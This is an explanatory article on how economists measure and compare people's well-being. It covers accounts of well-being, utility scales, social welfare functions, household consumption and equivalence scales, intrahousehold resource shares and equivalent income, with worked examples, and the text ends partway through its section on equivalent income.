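# Measuring and comparing people's well-being, and what happens when algorithms optimise the estimate

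## What it means to say how well off a person is

Well-being, or welfare, is how well a person's life is going for that person. Economists, statisticians and government departments estimate it to track living standards, to judge whether a policy did more good than harm, and to decide who should receive a limited benefit such as a cash payment. They cannot measure it directly, so they base numerical estimates on what households spend, what people choose, how people answer surveys and what people give up to look after relatives. Some governments also use statistical models to predict these numbers for people nobody has surveyed, and choose recipients based on the predictions.

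Economists call such a number a utility. The word can mean either how well off a person is or how highly an option ranks in that person's preferences. These are the same only if being well off consists in getting what one prefers, which is a contested view.

### Three accounts of well-being

Philosophers usually follow Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984) in sorting theories of well-being into three kinds. The oldest is hedonism, the view that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. The utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham held that the value of an experience depends mainly on its intensity and duration.

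The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine. A person plugged into the machine would have the experience of writing a great novel or bringing about world peace, and would never find out that none of it was real. If only experience matters, that person lacks nothing, yet Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* cautions against treating this as a quick refutation. Hedonists can reply that people who value novels and friendships for their own sake probably end up with more pleasure than people who pursue pleasure directly. If so, hedonists have reason to welcome the common intuition against the machine.

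On the second kind of theory, a person is well off when their desires or preferences are satisfied. Economists came to this view partly for practical reasons. Pleasure and pain can't be observed directly and are hard to compare between people, whereas choices can be observed and priced. But some of people's desires are about things outside their own lives. Parfit imagines someone who wants a sick stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but the well-wisher never hears of it. It seems odd to say this benefits the well-wisher, so perhaps only desires about one's own life should count.

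If well-being is the sum of satisfied desires, creating a desire and then satisfying it makes a person better off. In one of Derek Parfit's cases, someone injects you with a drug that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant but leaves you each morning with a very strong desire for another dose, which you can always satisfy. On this theory, the injection has improved your life. Parfit's remedy is to count only preferences about one's life, or a part of it, taken as a whole. This doesn't resolve John Rawls's example of a gifted mathematician who knows all the alternatives and most wants to count blades of grass. Some people accept that counting grass is then the best life for that person, and others take the case as a reason to give up the theory.

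Economists who base measures of well-being on preferences make similar adjustments. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, assume that the analyst first "launders" preferences, correcting those that rest on misinformation or contradict one another. They still defend deferring to the laundered preferences on grounds of autonomy, because a planner who scores Philippe as better off with something he likes less has replaced his judgment about his life with the planner's own. But laundered preferences may no longer match what people actually choose, and much of the appeal of using preferences was that choices can be observed.

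Objective list theories, the third kind, hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples include knowledge, developing one's abilities, and having children and being a good parent. His examples of bad things include being deceived or deprived of liberty. Critics call such lists élitist because they can imply that something improves a person's life when the person neither wants nor enjoys it. A hybrid theory avoids this by counting the items only when the person wants or enjoys them. The three-way division is a convention, and its borders are not sharp. For example, if a pleasure is just an experience one wants to continue, hedonism and desire theories become hard to tell apart.

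Each account has its own official statistics. *Measuring Subjective Well-being for Public Policy* (Dolan, Layard and Metcalfe, 2011), a paper for the UK's Office for National Statistics, links preference satisfaction with national income and with cost-benefit analysis, which values a benefit at what people would pay for it. It links objective lists with targets for literacy, health and other basic needs, and mental states with survey questions about happiness and satisfaction. It also reports that Peasgood applied all three accounts to the same people in the British Household Panel Survey. The results differed dramatically for parents, long-distance commuters and people with degrees, and between men and women. So the choice of account matters in practice, at least for some large groups.

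The most common survey question does not fit neatly into any of the three. The Happier Lives Institute's *The measurement of wellbeing* recommends the wording "How satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", with answers from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). A person can have a miserable week and still judge that their life is going well. Dolan and his co-authors class life satisfaction as an evaluation, separate from reports of feelings over short periods.

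### Ordinal and cardinal utility

Suppose Ida prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, and an economist wants to write this down as three numbers.

- Ordinal: (3, 2, 1) and (100, 2, 1) carry the same information, because both put tea first, coffee second and water last.
- Cardinal: (3, 2, 1) and (100, 2, 1) carry different information, because only in the first is the step from coffee to tea the same size as the step from water to coffee.

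Ordinal utility is only a ranking, so an economist may replace the numbers *U* with any others that keep the same order. Cardinal utility also records the relative size of the steps, so an economist may replace *U* only with *aU* + *b*, where *a* is positive. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. They have different zeros and different-sized degrees, but the larger of two rises in temperature is larger on both scales. With *a* = 10 and *b* = 2, Ida's (3, 2, 1) becomes (32, 22, 12), and the two steps are still equal.

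All of this concerns only Ida. If Omar also has cardinal utilities, and his utility for tea is 8, it does not follow that he enjoys tea more than Ida does. His scale has its own zero and unit, and we have not yet specified how it relates to hers.

### Comparing levels and comparing units

There are two main ways to compare people's well-being. A level comparison is a judgment about who is better off, such as that Ida in her situation is at least as well off as Omar in his. A unit comparison is a judgment about who gains or loses more, such as that moving from coffee to tea benefits Ida twice as much as it benefits Omar. Some economists deny that either kind of judgment has any factual content, but most questions about who should get what depend on at least one of them.

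The two judgments can favour different people. *Equality of What?* (Sen, 1979) describes a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any given income as another person does. To illustrate the effect with a simple formula that is not Sen's, suppose the disabled person's utility is the square root of their income, the other person's is twice the square root of theirs, and a total income of 100 is to be divided between them.

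Equal shares give the disabled person a utility of about 7.1 and the other person about 14.1, so the disabled person is worse off, and the total is about 21.2. The total is highest, at about 22.4, when the disabled person receives 20 and the other receives 80, because that is the only split at which one more unit of money would add the same utility to each person. This split lowers the disabled person's utility to about 4.5 and raises the other's to about 17.9. Equalising their utilities requires the reverse split, with 80 for the disabled person and 20 for the other, which leaves both at about 8.9 and cuts the total to about 17.9.

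Sen did not claim that disabled people generally gain less from money. At equal incomes a disabled person may well gain more, in which case maximising the total would favour them too. His point was that nothing guarantees this. He also noted that the two judgments require different evidence. If we can observe utility at all, we can observe how well off a person is now. A gain is the counterfactual difference between the life the person has and the life they would have with more money, so comparing gains requires a theory of what the money would do.

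Policymakers first need to work out which comparison their question requires. An office that wants to serve the worst-off applicant first has to compare levels of well-being. One that wants its budget to add as much well-being as possible has to compare units. Counting how many people fall below a decent minimum requires only a common zero, a line that means the same thing for everyone, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out. We can then tell which side of the line each person is on without comparing levels or units.

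The difficulty of comparing people also depends on the account of well-being. Pleasures are the hardest to compare, because each person has access only to their own. One way to compare preferences is to treat people as equally well off when they get what they most want. Someone content with cheap food and someone satisfied only by caviar would then count as equally well off once each had what they wanted, and it is not obvious that this is fair. Resources and basic capabilities are easier to compare, but only for someone who already accepts that they are the right things to count.

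Not everyone accepts that the two kinds of comparison are independent. *Interpersonal level comparability implies comparability of utility differences* argues that, under very general conditions, anyone who can compare levels in general can also compare differences. Adler and Decancq give a related argument. Suppose we can say that one change in Stacey's life matters more to her than a second change would. Suppose also that Thom undergoes that second change, with the same circumstances and preferences as Stacey would have before and after it. If people who match in both respects are equally well off, then Stacey's first change is also larger than Thom's. The argument seems right, but it assumes that we can already measure the size of changes within one life, so someone with only a ranking for each person cannot use it.

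### Social welfare functions

To choose between policies, a government has to combine many people's well-being into one verdict. A social welfare function is a rule that does this by ranking outcomes according to everyone's well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* gives the usual notation, *W*(*U*₁(*x*), …, *Uₙ*(*x*)), where *x* is an outcome and *U*₁(*x*) is the first person's utility in it. An analyst first assigns each person a number in each outcome, then applies the rule to the lists of numbers.

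The two most familiar rules are the sum and maximin. Utilitarians add up the numbers and prefer the outcome with the larger total. Under maximin, the better outcome is the one whose worst-off person is better off. Leximin refines maximin by breaking ties, comparing the second worst off, then the third, and so on. Maximin ranks (1, 2, 5), (1, 3, 5) and (1, 3, 6) as equally good, while leximin ranks (1, 3, 6) highest.

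To see what each rule needs, suppose a town can build either a road or a clinic, and the choice affects only Ann and Ben. With the road, Ann's well-being is 2 and Ben's is 9. With the clinic, Ann's is 5 and Ben's is 7.

| Numbers used | Road (Ann, Ben) | Clinic (Ann, Ben) | Larger sum | Higher minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 9 | 5, 7 | Clinic (12 against 11) | Clinic (5 against 2) |
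| 10 added to Ann's | 12, 9 | 15, 7 | Clinic (22 against 21) | Road (9 against 7) |
| All squared | 4, 81 | 25, 49 | Road (85 against 74) | Clinic (25 against 4) |

Suppose a clinic would put Ann's well-being at 5 and Ben's at 7, while a road would put Ann's at 2 and Ben's at 9. The clinic has the higher total, and maximin, which picks the plan with the higher minimum, also picks the clinic. Adding 10 to both of Ann's numbers leaves every gain and loss unchanged, so the clinic still has the higher total. But Ben is now worse off than Ann under either plan, so maximin picks the road. Squaring the four original numbers instead keeps their order, so maximin still picks the clinic, but Ann's gain from the clinic becomes 21 and Ben's loss 32, which gives the road the higher total. A utilitarian therefore needs units that mean the same for Ann and Ben, but not comparable levels. The reverse is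 true for anyone who wants to help the worst off.

d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, proved that the link is tighter than this example suggests. They began with three conditions. The ranking of two outcomes depends only on people's well-being in those two, an outcome is better if someone gains and nobody loses, and it makes no difference which person has which name. If gains are comparable between people and levels are not, the sum is the only rule that meets all three. If levels are comparable and gains are not, leximin is the only one left, given two more conditions: people with no stake in a decision do not affect it, and the rule is not one that always sides with the best-off person who has a stake. The sum satisfies those two as well. The information available is all that separates the rules.

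Better measurement does not settle the ethical choice between leximin and the sum. D'Aspremont and Gevers thought that a planner who could compare people at all could naturally compare both their levels of well-being and their gains. A later theorem by Deschamps and Gevers covers that case and shows that, under similar conditions, the rule must still be either leximin or, ties aside, the sum.

Without any comparisons of well-being between people, we can still approve a change that benefits everybody, which economists call a Pareto improvement, but most policies hurt someone. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem implies that if all we have is a separate ranking for each person, the only rule that meets the first two of the three conditions is to let one person's preferences decide. Presenting Sen's Nobel prize in economics, Erikson (1998) said in *Award ceremony speech* that one cannot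 draw any interesting conclusions about inequality without comparisons between people.

### Three households and one transfer

Suppose a welfare office has money for a single cash transfer and three households apply for it. The households are invented.

| Household | Members | Spending per month | Life satisfaction (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A retired woman living alone | 900 | 7 |
| B | A couple with two children under 14 | 2,000 | 6 (the respondent's answer) |
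| C | A daughter caring for her disabled father | 1,500 | 4 (the daughter's answer) |

The usual methods of estimating well-being disagree about which of the three households is worst off. Before the office can allocate the money on the basis of well-being, it has to measure how each household is doing and compare the results, so that the same number means the same thing for A as for C. It also has to weight the possible gains by deciding how much an improvement for one household counts against an improvement for another. Most offices cannot survey every applicant in depth, so it will probably have to predict some of the numbers from facts that are easier to collect.

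## Measuring living standards from household spending

An analyst calculates the monthly figures for households A, B and C (900, 2,000 and 1,500) from survey answers, and each figure may include amounts the household never paid. *Guidelines for Constructing Consumption Aggregates for Welfare Analysis* (Deaton and Zaidi, 2002) gave statistical offices a common method for calculating such figures. The same method underlies the World Bank's global poverty figures.

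### Building the total

Analysts usually start with food. They should count everything the household ate, including what it grew, received as a gift or got from an employer. In Nepal in 1996, food made up 64 percent of consumption, and more than half of that food did not come from a market. The food section of the 1996 Kyrgyz survey covered only purchases, so analysts had to work out how much home-grown food people ate from the questions about farming. Leaving this food out would have made their estimate of average food consumption 30 percent too low and made rural families look much poorer relative to urban ones than they were.

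Households don't buy the food they grow, so analysts have to assign it a price. Deaton and Zaidi recommend the price a household could get at the farm gate, because shop prices include transport and distribution costs. A carelessly chosen price can badly distort the results. In one survey, analysts valued well water at the price of the nearest water on sale, which was bottled water imported from a French spa. This made rural households appear far better off than urban ones.

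Refrigerators and bicycles need different treatment, because what benefits a household is using them, and it goes on using them for years after paying. Analysts therefore leave out the purchase price and add the value of a year's use. They imagine the household buying the item at the start of the year and selling it at the end, which costs roughly

*value × (r − π + δ)*

where *r* − *π* is the interest rate after inflation and *δ* is the fraction of the item that wears out in a year. If the real interest rate is 3 percent and wear is 17 percent, a refrigerator worth 500 adds 100 to the year's consumption. In the Nepalese data, televisions lost about 13 percent of their value a year and bicycles about 22 percent.

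The analyst values tenants' housing at the rent they pay. Owners pay no rent, so surveys often ask them what their home would cost to rent, but even confident answers can be badly wrong. Another method is to use the tenants in the survey to estimate how rent varies with the number of rooms, the roof, the sanitation and the region, and then predict a rent for each owner. Where hardly anyone rents, there may be no sensible basis for the prediction, and the best remaining option can be to leave housing out for everybody.

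If the retired woman in household A owns her house, her 900 might break down like this.

| Item | Value per month |
|---|---|
| Food from shops | 280 |
| Vegetables from her garden | 20 |
| Clothes, fuel, transport and similar | 280 |
| Use of furniture and appliances | 20 |
| Rent her house would fetch | 300 |
| Total | 900 |

She spends only 560 in cash. An analyst who counted only cash spending would make her look much poorer than a tenant with the same food, clothes and home.

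The total excludes taxes, loan repayments and purchases of financial assets because they are not consumption. It also excludes gifts to other households, which would be counted twice, once when given and again when the recipient spent them. Rare, large payments are left out because they make a household's spending look unlike that of a normal year. In Pakistan in 1991, fewer than 8 percent of households had paid a dowry in the past twelve months, but for those that had, it came to 20 percent of the year's consumption.

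Medical spending is the hardest item to handle. Counting a hospital bill as consumption makes a household appear better off when someone falls ill, but excluding it makes a sick person who got treatment look no better off than one who went without. Deaton and Zaidi lean towards excluding medical spending, partly because the amounts are so erratic.

The last step is to adjust for local prices. Suppose food in a village costs 25 percent more than the national reference price and everything else costs the same. For a family that spends 80 percent of its budget on food, 1,000 of spending is worth 840 at reference prices, compared with 920 for a neighbour who spends 40 percent on food. Deaton and Zaidi recommend this household-by-household calculation even where everyone shops in the same market, because it approximates money-metric utility, the spending a person would need at fixed reference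 prices to be as well off as they are now.

### Consumption or income

A farmer may earn most of the year's income in the weeks after the harvest, but the family eats all year. People save and borrow to even out their spending, at least over seasons and usually over a few years. An analyst can therefore learn much more about the year from two weeks of consumption than from two weeks of income. Income is also hard to measure when people work for themselves, since the family and the farm often share one set of accounts.

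Most rich countries measure poverty by income, largely because income data costs less to collect. Most of their workers earn wages, which a survey can cover in a few questions. In the United States, collecting spending data costs about five times as much per household as collecting income data.

Neither measure captures everything that matters to living standards. Two people can spend the same amount even if one of them commutes for two hours a day. Household C's total stays at 1,500 however many hours the daughter spends looking after her father.

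Deaton and Zaidi leave leisure out when measuring living standards, and suggest using surveys of how people spend their time as separate evidence. Adding leisure, valued at the person's wage, makes high earners look too well off unless the analyst also puts wages into the price index, because a higher wage makes each hour off more expensive. The problem is worse for unemployed people, because the method credits them with long hours of leisure at a wage nobody is offering them.

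Household spending totals also leave out public services. A family beside a free clinic and a family a day's walk from one can have the same total, and nobody has a reliable price for the difference. Economists sometimes ask people what they would pay for a service, but Deaton and Zaidi found the arguments against trusting the answers much more convincing than the arguments for trusting them. The omission is most misleading in comparisons between a country that provides health care or housing free and one where households pay for it.

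### From the household to the person

The totals are for households, but the welfare office wants to know about people. The simplest conversion is to divide each total by the number of household members. This gives 900 for A, 500 for B and 750 for C, which makes B, the couple with two children, the poorest of the three.

Dividing by headcount treats a four-year-old as needing as much as an adult, and it ignores the savings from sharing things such as a kitchen. An equivalence scale is a divisor that adjusts for differences in need, savings from sharing, or both. The modified OECD scale, common in Europe, counts the first adult as 1, each further adult as 0.5 and each child under 14 as 0.3. Household B then counts as 2.1 people and C as 1.5. The square-root scale divides by the square root of the household's size, which is 2 for B and about 1.41 for C.

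Deaton and Zaidi use a more flexible formula, (*A* + *αK*)^*θ*, for a household with *A* adults and *K* children. Here *α* is the cost of a child relative to an adult, and *θ* controls the savings from sharing, with no savings at *θ* = 1. In the simplest case, a household of adults, *θ* equals the share of spending that goes on things only one person can use. Poor families spend most of their money on food, and two people can't eat the same food, so Deaton and Zaidi suggest a *θ* of about 0.9 for poor countries, with *α* at 0.25 or 0.33. The US National Research Council recommended 0.75 for both in the United States.

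| Scale | A | B | C | Poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per head | 900 | 500 | 750 | B |
| Modified OECD | 900 | 952 | 1,000 | A |
| Square root | 900 | 1,000 | 1,061 | A |
| *α* = 0.25, *θ* = 0.9 | 900 | 877 | 804 | C |
| *α* = 0.75, *θ* = 0.75 | 900 | 782 | 892 | B |

Each household is the poorest on at least one scale that serious people have recommended. None of these scales allows for disability. If 160 of C's monthly spending goes on medicines and taxis that the father needs only because of his disability, C has 1,340 left for everything else. On the modified OECD scale, that is 893 per equivalent adult, which makes C the poorest instead of A.

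The choice affects national statistics in the same way. Old people tend to live in small households and children in large ones, so a scale that assumes large savings from sharing makes children look better off relative to the elderly. Deaton and Zaidi call their own method arbitrary and advise analysts to report spending per head alongside it. If varying *α* and *θ* within the sensible range changes a comparison between children and the elderly, they see little alternative to admitting failure, and suggest comparing death rates or illness instead.

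### Inferring the cost of a child

IZA World of Labor's *Measuring the cost of children* objects that official scales have no basis in economic theory and recommends estimating the cost of children from what families buy. Two early ways of doing this, Engel's and Rothbarth's, give very different answers.

Ernst Engel noticed in the nineteenth century that poorer households spend a larger share of their budget on food, and he used the food share to gauge the well-being of families of any size. By his method, a couple with a child is as well off as a childless couple when both spend the same share on food. In 1943, Erwin Rothbarth looked instead at goods that only adults use, such as alcohol, tobacco and adult clothing. If parents spend less on these after a birth, the analyst works out what loss of income would have caused the same cut and treats that loss as the cost of the child.

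To compare the methods, suppose a couple spends 1,000 a month, half on food and half on adult goods, and would spend a quarter of any extra money on food. They then have a baby who needs 100 worth of food a month and nothing else, while their budget stays at 1,000.

The parents have 900 left for themselves and cut their spending on adult goods from 500 to 425. A childless couple would make the same cut after losing 100 of income, so Rothbarth's method puts the cost of the baby at 100, which is correct. Engel's method uses the food share, which has risen from 50 to 57.5 percent. The family would need a budget of 1,300 to bring it back to 50 percent, so the baby appears to cost 300.

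Engel's method fails here because a baby consumes almost nothing but food. If the parents receive exactly what the baby costs, they can live just as before, but the family's food share will still be higher. J. L. Nicholson made this objection in 1976, and it seems decisive. Rothbarth's method has smaller problems. It works in the example only because the baby doesn't change what the parents like to do. Real parents go out less in the evening whatever their income, and an analyst who counted restaurant meals as an adult good would mistake this change of habit for a shortage of money.

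*The Measurement of Child Costs* (2009) extends Rothbarth's approach to allow for savings from living together. The extended method still needs at least one good that only adults use.

### Why purchases cannot settle the matter

Robert Pollak and Terence Wales showed in 1979 that more data on purchases can't establish which scale is right without further assumptions.

The cost function *c*(*u*, *p*, *z*) is the least money that a household of composition *z* needs, at prices *p*, to reach well-being *u*. Economists can estimate how a household's purchases change with its budget and with prices, and each cost function implies a particular pattern of purchases. Suppose we replace *u* with *φ*(*u*, *z*), where *φ* rises with *u* but can differ between a couple and a couple with a child. Among households of the same composition, this relabels the levels of well-being without changing which baskets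 are better, so every household buys exactly what it bought before. But it can change how the well-being of a couple with a child compares with that of a couple without one, and therefore the cost of the child.

In the example above, one analyst could say that the family of three needs 1,100 to be as well off as the childless couple on 1,000, and another could say 1,300. Both would predict every purchase correctly. A family's purchases show how it ranks baskets, much as Ida's three numbers showed how she ranked her drinks, but they don't show which basket would make it as well off as another family.

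Suppose children had the same tastes as their parents and each received a fixed fraction of whatever an adult receives. No record of the household's shopping could reveal that fraction, because the household would buy the same things however it divided them.

Most parents choose to have children, and presumably think they are better off with a child and less money. If an equivalence scale measured parents' overall well-being, a child might therefore have a negative cost. Anyone using a scale has to set this benefit aside and consider only material living standards.

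Blackorby and Donaldson (1993), in *Adult-equivalence scales and the economic implementation of interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, studied scales that divide a household's income by the same number at every level of income. Such a scale is valid only if two equally well-off households would remain equally well off whenever their incomes changed by the same proportion. For example, if a couple with an income of 1,000 is as well off as a family with one child and an income of 1,300, the two must also be equally well off at 10,000 and 13,000. The cost of the child would then rise from 300 to 3,000. Purchases alone cannot confirm this condition, because it is partly about how well-being compares between households.

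Another approach treats children like a rise in prices. A father pays double for soft drinks when he buys one for his child as well as himself, but the price of his beer stays the same, so he has a reason to switch to beer. Economists could not estimate scales of this kind from a single survey. Lewbel (1989), in *Identification and Estimation of Equivalence Scales under Weak Separability*, showed that a more general version can be estimated that way, but the analyst still has to assume that children affect a family's living standard the way prices do.

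A third option is to ask households what income they would call "good" or "bad" and see how the answers vary with household size. This is the Leyden method, developed in the Netherlands by Bernard van Praag. The Dutch answers implied that a household of four needs only about 27 percent more income than a person living alone. Deaton and Zaidi found this not credible. They suggested that people who enjoy large households tend to live in them, and also tend to report that they can manage on little.

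### Who gets what inside the household

Every scale described so far gives all members of a household the same living standard. On the modified OECD scale, the mother, the father and both children in household B each count as living on 952. Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2026) reviewed the evidence in *Individual-Level Inequality* and found that household totals hide substantial differences in how families divide time, money and goods.

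Surveys rarely record which household member consumed what. Economists therefore estimate each member's resource share, the fraction of the household's spending that the member consumes. They use a collective model, which treats a household as several people with their own preferences who divide a budget. The model does not specify how they divide it, whether by bargaining, affection or habit, but it assumes the outcome is efficient, meaning that no other arrangement would make one member better off without making another worse off.

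Browning, Chiappori and Lewbel (2013) built an influential model of this kind in *Estimating Consumption Economies of Scale, Adult Equivalence Scales, and Household Bargaining Power*. It combines the household members' preferences, a rule for how they settle disagreements, and a description of how living together lets them share goods. It can estimate how much money a married woman would need to keep her present standard of living if she lived alone. Comparing the woman with herself avoids some of the problems of comparing a couple with a single person, but it requires her tastes to be the same in both situations.

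Children don't live alone, so nobody can observe their tastes from the spending of single-person households. In 2013, Geoffrey Dunbar, Arthur Lewbel and Krishna Pendakur proposed another method and applied it to child poverty in Malawi. It starts with goods, usually clothing, that an analyst can assign to one type of household member.

If a household spends more on men's clothes than on women's, the man might control more of the money or just care more about clothes. Researchers can't tell which from the amounts alone, but with one extra assumption they can tell from how the amounts change with the household's budget.

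1. Let *y* be the household's total spending and *η* a member's resource share, so that the member has a personal budget of *ηy*.
2. Assume the member spends a fraction *a* + *b* ln(*ηy*) of this personal budget on clothing. The number *a* can differ between men, women and children, but *b*, the response to having more money, must be the same for all.
3. The member's clothing then takes up a fraction *η*(*a* + *b* ln(*ηy*)) of the household's whole budget. When ln *y* rises by 1, this fraction changes by *ηb*.
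4. Estimate that change for each kind of member by comparing richer and poorer households. The resource shares sum to 1, so the changes sum to *b*, and dividing each change by the sum gives the resource share.

For households like B, an analyst might find changes of −0.010 for the man's clothing, −0.008 for the woman's and −0.007 for the two children's together. Dividing each change by their sum, −0.025, gives resource shares of 40, 32 and 28 percent. Of the 2,000 that B spends, the man consumes 800, the woman 640 and each child 280. If the poverty line is 450 per person, nobody in B is poor when spending is divided equally, at 500 each, but both children are poor under the estimated shares.

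The method gives unreliable estimates if clothing's share of the budget hardly changes with total spending, because the analyst then divides by a number close to zero. It also gives wrong estimates if *b* differs between men and women, or if clothes pass from one child to the next.

### Checking the estimates against what people consumed

Testing these estimates requires data on what each person in a household consumed. Bargain, Lacroix and Tiberti were the first to do this, using individual spending data from Bangladesh, in *Intrahousehold Resource Allocation and Individual Poverty* (2021). Of the goods they tried, clothing gave the estimates that best matched the data, and the model produced accurate poverty rates for adults and children. They concluded that poverty analysts should routinely use collective models.

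Palacios-Lopez, Gaddis and colleagues (2025) ran a more detailed test in *Intrahousehold Allocation of Public and Private Goods and Poverty Measurement*. Their data come from a World Bank survey of about 1,000 Bangladeshi households in May and June 2024, each with at least one married couple. Interviewers recorded the weight of a day's meals and who ate them, asked all the adults about their own purchases, and listed which members used each room and appliance. The researchers then calculated each person's consumption and compared it with the predictions that Dunbar and his co-authors' method made from various goods.

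| Share of household resources, per person | Man | Woman | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 29% | 24% | 19% |
| Predicted from clothing | 30% | 21% | 20% |
| Predicted from meat and other animal products | 31% | 23% | 14% |
| Predicted from health spending | 32% | 16% | 24% |

Clothing worked well on average, even with only the totals for men's, women's and children's clothes that ordinary surveys collect. Other goods worked less well. Estimates based on goods that only adults use put the man's share at 42 percent. In principle every suitable good should give the same estimate, so an analyst with no individual records to check against could choose the wrong good and get a badly wrong answer. A simpler version of the method, which uses ordinary linear regression, overstated children's shares by 12 to 18 percentage points when applied to clothing.

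The observed figures also show how much poverty a household average can miss. At the World Bank's poverty line at the time, $2.15 a day, 5 percent of men, 10 percent of women and more than 25 percent of children were poor. The households in the analysis were couples, with or without children, so at least roughly half of the poor women must have lived with a man who was not poor. Caitlin Brown, Martin Ravallion and Dominique van de Walle similarly reported in 2019 that most of Africa's nutritionally deprived women and children do not live in poor households.

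A model can estimate the average share almost correctly and still be wrong about who is poor. The estimate based on clothing put women's share only three points too low, but this more than doubled their estimated poverty rate because many women lived just above the poverty line. Recording which person used each item of clothing brought the estimated rate to within about two points of the observed one. The model also predicted too few households with very unequal shares, where a per-head figure is most misleading.

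The individual records are not perfect either. Palacios-Lopez and colleagues used one day's meals to divide food for the whole year, and they assumed that some shared items were split equally. They also applied the same poverty line to small children and grown men. Whether a child who consumes 19 percent of the household's resources is worse off than a father who consumes 29 percent depends on how much less the child needs. Even with a complete record of who consumed what, an analyst would need an equivalence scale to compare them.

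## Reading welfare from the choices people make

Purchases show something about what each person would rather have, though they can't show whether one family is better off than another. If Ida buys tea when coffee costs the same, economists infer that she ranks tea above coffee. They call this kind of inference revealed preference. With enough of her choices, they can work out how she ranks many baskets of goods, and then how much money a change in prices or circumstances is worth to her.

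### What the inference needs

The choices first have to be consistent. In its simplest form, the weak axiom of revealed preference requires that a person who picks tea when coffee is available never picks coffee when tea is available. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (2023) restates the classical result that choices satisfy the axiom exactly when they reveal a ranking that accounts for all of them. People can break the axiom without being confused. Someone may have no settled view about which of two very different jobs is better, and *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) notes that such a person may make circular choices if forced to choose.

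For the ranking to show what is good for a person, they must know what the options are and what each is like, as well as choose consistently. Someone may consistently buy a useless medicine because they falsely believe it works. Da Costa, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation Methods and Equivalent Income*, add the condition that nothing in the market prevents people from getting what they want. They see a more basic limitation in that people don't choose some of the things that matter most to them, such as their health.

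### What a price rise costs one person

Suppose Ida has 1,000 a month to spend on food and other goods, both priced at 1 per unit. Her purchases fit the utility function √(*fg*), where *f* is units of food and *g* is units of other goods, so she always spends half her money on each. The price of food then rises to 1.44.

Ida's cost function, the least money she needs to reach utility *u*, is *c*(*u*, *p*) = 2*u*√(*p_f p_g*), where *p_f* and *p_g* are the two prices. Prices and utility are *p*₀ and *u*₀ before the rise, and *p*₁ and *u*₁ after it. Economists measure her loss in two ways.

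- Compensating variation is *c*(*u*₀, *p*₁) − *c*(*u*₀, *p*₀), the extra money that would make her as well off at the new prices as she was before.
- Equivalent variation is *c*(*u*₀, *p*₀) − *c*(*u*₁, *p*₀), the money she could lose at the old prices and be as well off as the price rise leaves her.

| Situation | Food | Other goods | Utility | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 500 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
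| After the rise | 347 | 500 | 417 | 1,000 |
| New prices, old utility | 417 | 600 | 500 | 1,200 |
| Old prices, new utility | 417 | 417 | 417 | 833 |

The compensating variation is 200 and the equivalent variation is 167. The compensating variation is larger because money buys less after the price rise, so more is needed to make up the same loss. Giving Ida enough to buy her old basket would cost 220, which is more than she needs, because she can switch some of her spending away from food.

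Money-metric utility applies the same cost function to any situation, using one set of reference prices. With the old prices as the reference, Ida's money-metric utility falls from 1,000 to 833. With the new prices, it falls from 1,200 to 1,000. The choice of reference prices changes these amounts but never the ranking of Ida's own situations. The particular utility numbers we started with don't affect the amounts. If we had squared them all, every amount of money in the table would be the same.

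Statistical offices rarely estimate a cost function for each household. The price adjustment that Deaton and Zaidi recommend would use the old prices to value what Ida buys after the rise. This gives 847, fairly close to the exact 833. Whether her loss of 167 can be added to someone else's gain is a separate question.

### Adding health to income

Money-metric utility corrects for prices, but it treats two people with the same tastes and spending as equally well off even if one of them is in pain. Equivalent income extends the idea to health, work, safety and other things that people care about and can't simply buy. It is the income that, with reference health and other conditions, a person would find as good as their actual situation. If *y* is actual income and WTP (willingness to pay) is the most the person would give up to reach the reference conditions, then

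*equivalent income = y − WTP*

Suppose Ida and Omar each have an income of 2,000 a month. Ida is in full health, while Omar has chronic back pain and would give up at most 500 a month to be rid of it. With full health as the reference, Ida's equivalent income is 2,000 and Omar's is 1,500, so Omar is worse off. If his income rose to 2,400 and he would still give up at most 500, his equivalent income would be 1,900, so he would still be worse off than Ida despite having the higher income.

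The reference level is an ethical choice, and most researchers use full health. One attraction is that the measure then ranks any two healthy people by income alone, whatever they think about illness. If the reference were poor health, a healthy person who dreaded illness would have a higher equivalent income than an equally rich and healthy person who didn't.

### Finding out what people would give up

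The calculation for Omar depends on the figure of 500. Researchers have three main ways of getting such a figure.

The first is to look at actual choices. We can infer something about how people value free time from the hours they work at a given wage, and about how they value safety from the extra pay they require for dangerous jobs. These choices have real consequences, but the inference about safety assumes that workers know the risks and could get a safer job. This method doesn't help much with Omar's back, because nobody has ever offered him a choice between the pain and the money.

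The second way is to ask people directly. In a survey by Fleurbaey and co-authors, respondents said how much they would have been willing to cut their monthly spending over the past year in return for perfect health. This gives a separate figure for each person, but the question is hard to answer. In a pilot survey of 542 people around Marseille, a fifth refused to answer or didn't know. In another small survey, some respondents were puzzled by the idea of spending less when healthy, because they would have expected to go out and spend more.

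What people say they would pay may also differ from what they actually pay. In studies that compare the two, mostly about the environment, the stated amount averages about twice the real payment, though the median ratio is only about 1.4. Evidence on the risk of death points the other way. Economists express what people would pay for small reductions in this risk as a total per death avoided. One review of actual choices found an average of $13.5 million, and a follow-up review of survey answers found an average of $10.3 million. Da Costa and colleagues regard the difference between fields as unexplained, so there is no standard correction to apply to Omar's answer.

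The third way uses life satisfaction. Researchers take a large survey and estimate how people's scores vary with income and health, in an equation such as

*score = a + β* ln(*income*) *+ γ × health + other factors*

The ratio *γ*/*β* shows how much income makes up for a given loss of health. If *h* is a person's health and *h̄* is the reference level, the formula for equivalent income becomes

*y × exp[(γ/β)(h − h̄)]*

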